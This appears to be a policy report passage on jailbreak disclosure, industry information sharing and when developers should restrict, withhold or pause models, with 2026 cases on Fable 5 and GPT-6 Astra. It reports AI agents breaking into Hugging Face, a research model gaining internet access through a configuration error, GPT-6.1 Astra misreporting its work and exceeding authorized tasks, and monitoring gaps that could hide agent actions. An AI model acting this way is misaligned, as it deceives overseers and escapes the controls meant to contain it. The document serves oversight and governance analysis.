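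This work produced FLARE-AI, a tool that asks the reporter three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm, and selects further questions based on the answers. Only six fields are required. The reporter can download the finished report or choose which of dozens of developers, agencies and databases the software sends it to. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the damage from a break-in, but a reporter could still send a working jailbreak to a company with poor security.

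One possible destination is CERT/CC's case-management platform. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC's staff can check, contact the companies concerned and issue a CVE ID. That would make the 2021 thought experiment ordinary practice. But FLARE-AI was released only in July 2026, and its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

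### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main private channel between developers is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed in March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model, and the methods they use
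- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

The members had tried something similar on a small scale before they signed. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member companies. It gave no examples of a jailbreak that one company reported and another then blocked. It also hasn't published how many items members have shared, which companies contributed them or how long fixes took. The Future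 of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), had already said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no further progress update.

The Forum can't publish the jailbreaks, but it could publish yearly totals and the median time to a fix without helping an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use the channel. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the channel is busy or a few companies have used it once or twice.

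The channel also has gaps. Three of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 notice came from companies outside the Frontier Model Forum (DeepSeek, Mistral and X). Grok 4.5, one of the two models in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, also comes from a non-member. The Forum plans to bring in other leading developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. For now, telling the Forum does not complete the third step of the procedure, and the Forum says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

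The best outside evidence that members share information through the Forum concerns a commercial threat. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

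Companies have much better incentives to share warnings about distillation than about jailbreaks. A company that shares a jailbreak reveals its own weakness and helps its competitors fix theirs. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. If one company tells the others how to recognise a copier, all of them may lose fewer customers to a cheap imitation, and the sender can expect useful warnings in return. The commercial loss from sharing in the earlier calculation would therefore become a gain. Distillation is also a safety concern, because copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have a reason to cooperate even without it.

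Even so, people familiar with the effort said that uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies shared. This worry may apply less to jailbreaks, because regulators have more reason to suspect companies that combine against a rival than companies that warn each other about a flaw. The report shows that the Forum's channel can work when its members want it to, but not how often they use it when only safety is at stake.

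### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC eventually handle most of the procedure. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them on a common scale with outside specialists' help. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to fix the problem, and help the developers share defences. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, help the finder publish, and release figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

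Parts of this already exist. FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't grade them or run an embargo, and the SAFE proposal covers incidents and near misses. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse has a different purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it handles flaws that AI models discover in ordinary software and passes them on through CERT/CC's platform.

The clearinghouse would notify only affected developers. In the worked example, sending an exploit to four companies did more harm than good because it worked on only one in ten of their models. If the clearinghouse first tested the exploit and told only companies whose models failed, *a* would be 1 for each of them. Each notice would then be worth 35, against about 6 in expected damage from a leak. To do this, the clearinghouse would need permission to run dangerous jailbreaks on every major model, and it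 would hold a collection of working exploits that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. One theft could expose several companies' models at once, which a theft from a single developer's bug bounty could not do.

Funding and participation are also problems. If developers pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale, they could press for lenient grades, a risk that also exists when they grade reports themselves. Published figures would make leniency easier to notice. Joining would be voluntary unless governments required it, and the developers that now ignore reports have the least reason to join. CERT/CC partly solves this problem by publishing after 45 days even if the vendor never replies. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could do the same, as long as it announced only that the flaw existed and that the company had not responded.

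## When sharing cannot remove the danger: restricting access, withholding release or pausing

The two testers reported their universal cyber jailbreak to the model's developer, and the obvious fix was a classifier that reads whole conversations. Suppose the classifier blocks so much legitimate programming that the company has to switch it off, and its engineers have no other fix ready. Telling four more developers might help them protect their own models, but this one would stay vulnerable, because only the company that runs a model can change it.

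Until there is an adequate fix, the developer can reduce the harm only by restricting access to the model, withholding it if it is unreleased, or pausing.

Low sharing value alone never justifies restricting a model. Leaving the model available also has to do more harm than restricting it, and the restriction has to prevent that harm instead of moving it to another company's model. An exploit that is useless to other developers may also be useless to attackers, in which case nobody needs to restrict the model.

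Whether to restrict or withdraw a model also depends on whether the problem without a fix is a single jailbreak or jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so for most single exploits a restriction only gives the company time to make the fix. Jailbreaks in general have no known fix, but if that were a reason to withdraw a model, developers would have to withdraw every model.

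### What each step stops

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting functions | Dangerous tasks, such as writing attack code, for most users | Tasks the block doesn't cover, and jailbreaks of the block itself |
| Limiting users | Attackers whom the developer hasn't approved | Misuse by approved users, or by someone who steals their accounts |
| Withdrawing the model | All use outside the company | Harmful outputs that people have already saved, and the company's own use |
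| Withholding release | Outside use of a new model | Testing and staff use, during which the model may misbehave |
| Pausing training | Growth in the model's abilities, and misconduct during training | Every model the company has already released |

All of these steps work only while the developer controls the model, so they come too late once it has published the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model in 2025. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post reported by Samaa TV.

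The right step also depends on who or what is causing the harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes malicious people who use a model to attack others from a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Restricting who can use a model mainly helps against malicious people. A model can misbehave in its developer's test environment before any customer has access to it, and the developer may then have to pause training or testing.

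### When a suspension is worth its cost

Suppose that leaving a jailbroken model available does 5 units of expected harm a day. Suspending it costs 30 at once, because customers have built products on it, and then 3 a day in lost use. All these numbers are invented. If a fix takes T days:

harm avoided = 5 × T

cost of suspension = 30 + 3 × T

The suspension is worthwhile if 5T is greater than 30 + 3T, which is when the fix takes more than 15 days. A ten-day suspension would avoid 50 units of harm and cause 60. A thirty-day suspension would avoid 150 and cause 120.

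This assumes that attackers give up when they lose access. If some of them switch to another model, a share *s* of the avoided harm comes back, and the break-even point becomes:

T = 30 ÷ (5 × (1 − s) − 3)

At s = 20%, the suspension is worthwhile only if the fix takes more than 30 days, instead of 15. At s = 40%, the suspension prevents only 3 units of harm a day. That equals its daily loss, so it can never make up for the initial loss of 30, however long the fix takes.

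A partial restriction can do better than a full suspension. Suppose the developer blocks only the model's cybersecurity functions, causing a loss of 5 at once and 0.5 a day but stopping 80% of the harm. The avoided harm offsets the loss in less than two days if nobody switches, and in less than three if switching brings back 40% of that harm. If the block stopped only 30% of the harm, offsetting the loss would take five days, and with no switching a full suspension would be better for any fix that took more than 25 days.

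Very short suspensions are inefficient because every suspension causes an initial loss. Taking the model offline for two days to check a report would cause a total loss of 36, so it would make sense only if the suspected harm were more than 18 a day. A government or developer that acts before checking a report therefore needs reason to think the flaw is far more serious than the one in this example.

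The calculation changes when the model itself is the danger. There is no attacker to switch to a competitor, so *s* is close to zero unless another company's model behaves the same way. If the model is unreleased, no customers depend on it, so the initial loss may be small too. Both differences make a pause or a delayed release easier to justify than withdrawing a model that people already use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

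Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. At their suggestion, he also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

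Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shortly after 5 p.m. The company now needed government approval before it let any foreign national use either model, even one of its own employees. It had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that essentially had the model read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

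Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had left out. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

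If those tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere, and *s* was close to 100% for this jailbreak. On the invented numbers, a 19-day outage would have done 87 units of harm and prevented almost none. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. It reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's decision to release the model, but it isn't an independent finding that the jailbreak was harmless.

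Officials described the dispute differently. In a post reported by Fortune, White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Others called the export controls a last resort after hours of begging, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, a privacy association. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no sign before the warning that the government saw a national security threat. These accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic could have had no warning before Friday and then argued with officials for much of the day.

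The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision rested on the agency's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported.

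The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards for a jailbreak to bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that, before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls and officials were already unhappy about how many organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government would shut down any model with a narrow jailbreak.

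The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, the government had required.

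Anthropic eventually solved the problem with a partial restriction. It could probably have kept Fable 5 online while it trained the classifier, perhaps by temporarily blocking a wider range of security work. But if the government was mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, the classifier would have addressed only part of its concern.

### GPT-6 Astra and its limited functions

OpenAI restricted Astra because of its cyber capabilities, without waiting for anyone to find a jailbreak. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. During testing, Astra had discovered two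 unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack, and in a separate assessment it had broken out of a hardened web browser.

OpenAI had to act under its own policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

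OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 but held back the most dangerous functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity, and vetted defenders were to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

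This is a stronger case for restriction than Fable 5. Astra's abilities were new, so attackers could not easily get the same help elsewhere, and OpenAI did not have to take away anything customers already relied on. The restriction also covers jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. But it depends on OpenAI choosing its testers well and on the safeguards in the public version, because a good enough jailbreak would give an ordinary user some of what the testers have.

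### Misconduct by the model and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat what its agents had done at Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking test in that incident and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and a model that passes may still misbehave in a different situation.

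In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

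Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains why this was hard to fix. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but such persistence can lead an agent to use tools it shouldn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles.

The argument for withholding release is hard to dispute here. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain the model, and approving its users would not have helped, because a well-meaning customer could have given it an ordinary task and been harmed by the result. Customers also still had the earlier Astra. OpenAI said it would study what had caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model. By November, Gray Swan's public tracker had results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one version had not stopped OpenAI from building the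 next.

Withholding a model from release doesn't make it safe for its developer to run. An unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key part in the Hugging Face breach, and Fortune reported that the company had deactivated it.

### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let projects resume as each met new security requirements. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28.

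OpenAI said its pause did not stop all research, training or customer-facing products. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. Even so, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

On September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access despite the improvements made in August. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, along with much of their internal use, and resumed 11 days later.

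During the second pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the live internet (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). They found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from the company's monitors. OpenAI fixed these flaws and misconfigurations before it restarted training on October 1.

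OpenAI chose the conditions for both restarts and judged for itself whether it had met them. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a pause if someone other than the developer checked the fixes before it ended.

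A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic at first argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

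The two companies' actions were more alike than their statements. Both stopped the work they considered most dangerous and continued the rest. These pauses gave them time to repair test environments and monitoring, which engineers can do in weeks. It is much harder to say how long a company should pause for a model that deceives its users, because nobody knows how long that problem will take to solve.

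### Lost defensive use

The same skills help people find flaws in their own software before criminals do, so a restriction that keeps out attackers can also keep out defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found after the breach. Speaking about Fable 5, Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules. He said he had used a less capable Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration.

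Developers reply that they can give defenders separate access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Mythos so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

These programmes help the organisations that get in. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model more than a bank does but be less likely to get approval. Anthropic blocks hacking and penetration testing on Fable 5, even though professionals do both legitimately, and expects to keep blocking them until it can better limit access to people it can trust. The same request can be harmless or criminal depending on who makes it, so faster approval would reduce the burden on legitimate users more than further adjustments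 to the classifier would.

### Overreaction to narrow flaws

Anthropic objected that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Such a rule would also punish companies for testing, because a developer that looked hard for jailbreaks would find some and have to withdraw its model, while one that never looked could keep its model on the market.

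A threshold based on severity avoids this problem. The severity scales that followed the Fable 5 dispute could provide one. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's own scale.

But a government can't always wait for a careful rating. Officials had reason to worry on June 12, because Anthropic had said that models of this class had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. If the jailbreak had unlocked those skills, even a few days of exposure might have caused serious harm. The government could have asked Anthropic to block the affected function while CAISI compared Fable 5 with other models. Since Anthropic later found that all the models it tried could write the same exploit code, the comparison might not have taken long.

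Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written export law for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could require officials to present their evidence and state the conditions for lifting an order, which would make it easier for a company to comply.

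### Attackers who switch models

In the calculation, a suspension becomes pointless when 40% of the harm it would avoid happens anyway through other models. The real share depends on the capability. It was probably very high for the help that the Amazon jailbreak unlocked. It was probably low for Astra's best attack skills in September 2026, but it will rise as other companies catch up.

A developer can estimate the share by running the same tasks on its competitors' models, as Anthropic did after the event. The tests should include models that are easy to jailbreak, since attackers would probably move to those first, and open-weight models, whose owners can't join a suspension.

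Coordination can reduce switching. If several companies restricted the same function at the same time and the share fell from 40% to 10%, the suspension in the example would become worthwhile for any fix that took more than 20 days. It would still give defenders only limited time to repair their software, because open-weight models would eventually reach the same level.

### The competitive cost

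A company that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. PYMNTS drew this contrast in August with the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. If the competitor is also less careful, the first company's restraint could even leave the world less safe.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it made that pledge conditional. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

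One reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops and an equally capable competitor continues, Anthropic alone is disadvantaged and dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. But the exception applies when companies are close together, which is when the race models described earlier predict that they will take less care over safety. If every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race. The argument is also stronger for dangers that any company's model could create than for misconduct by Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic's agents are breaking into other organisations' systems, pausing them prevents harm whatever its competitors do.

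The events of 2026 suggest that short, targeted pauses harm companies less than they might fear. OpenAI announced its slowdown on August 18. Sixteen days later it began releasing Astra, which it claimed surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A pause may also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the slowdown. These examples provide little evidence about how much a six-month pause would harm a company.

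Companies could also agree to slow down together. In August, Altman called for common safety standards across the industry, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, and the leading developers signed a joint letter about pacing their work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. Such an agreement would have to specify who decides when a company has met the standards. Otherwise each company could declare itself ready as soon as a competitor seemed about to release something, and the others could not check whether it was.

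### Telling others about a flaw that has no fix

The argument for restricting an exploit starts from the fact that sharing it can't fix the flaw. Telling people that the flaw exists, without giving them the prompt that exploits it, can still help them decide what to do. A hospital could disconnect an AI agent from its patient records until the developer has a fix. A testing company could move its work on the model to a more isolated system, and another developer could delay a release while it checks for the same weakness.

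A competitor a few days from releasing a similar model has no customers for it yet, so suppose a delay costs only 1 unit a day, while releasing the model with the flaw would do 5 units of harm a day. If there is a 25% chance that the model has the flaw, the expected harm is 1.25 units a day, and the company should wait while it checks. At 10%, the expected harm is 0.5 units a day, and waiting isn't worthwhile. The transfer rates measured for earlier exploits could help the company choose between these estimates.

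An open-weight developer has more reason to wait, because it can't withdraw the model if the check finds the flaw. Even with a 10% chance of the flaw, the expected harm from a year of exposure would be about 180 units. Delaying the release by 30 days to run the check would lose 30 units.

OpenAI's statement of August 7 worked similarly, although it concerned a dangerous capability rather than an exploit. The company published it the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Attackers could not use the news because Astra was unreleased and OpenAI gave no technical details. Government agencies and safety organisations could prepare to test the model, and OpenAI promised its outside testers advice on securing their systems. Competitors also learned that OpenAI was ahead in hacking ability, which might have encouraged them to speed up.

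A warning without details can justify small precautions that are easy to reverse, but it is a poor basis for withdrawing a model that millions of people use, because the recipient can't tell a trivial flaw from a catastrophic one. Before withdrawing the model, an official would need to know how severe the flaw is, who has confirmed it, whether other models offer the same help and how soon the developer expects to have a fix. Amazon's researchers and Anthropic could have supplied all of this without giving the prompt to anyone else.

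The response to a warning also affects whether people will give the next one. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Other companies may now hesitate to mention a minor jailbreak to an official if it could lead to a worldwide shutdown the next day. If the government published how severe a flaw must be before it acts, companies could report small flaws without that worry.
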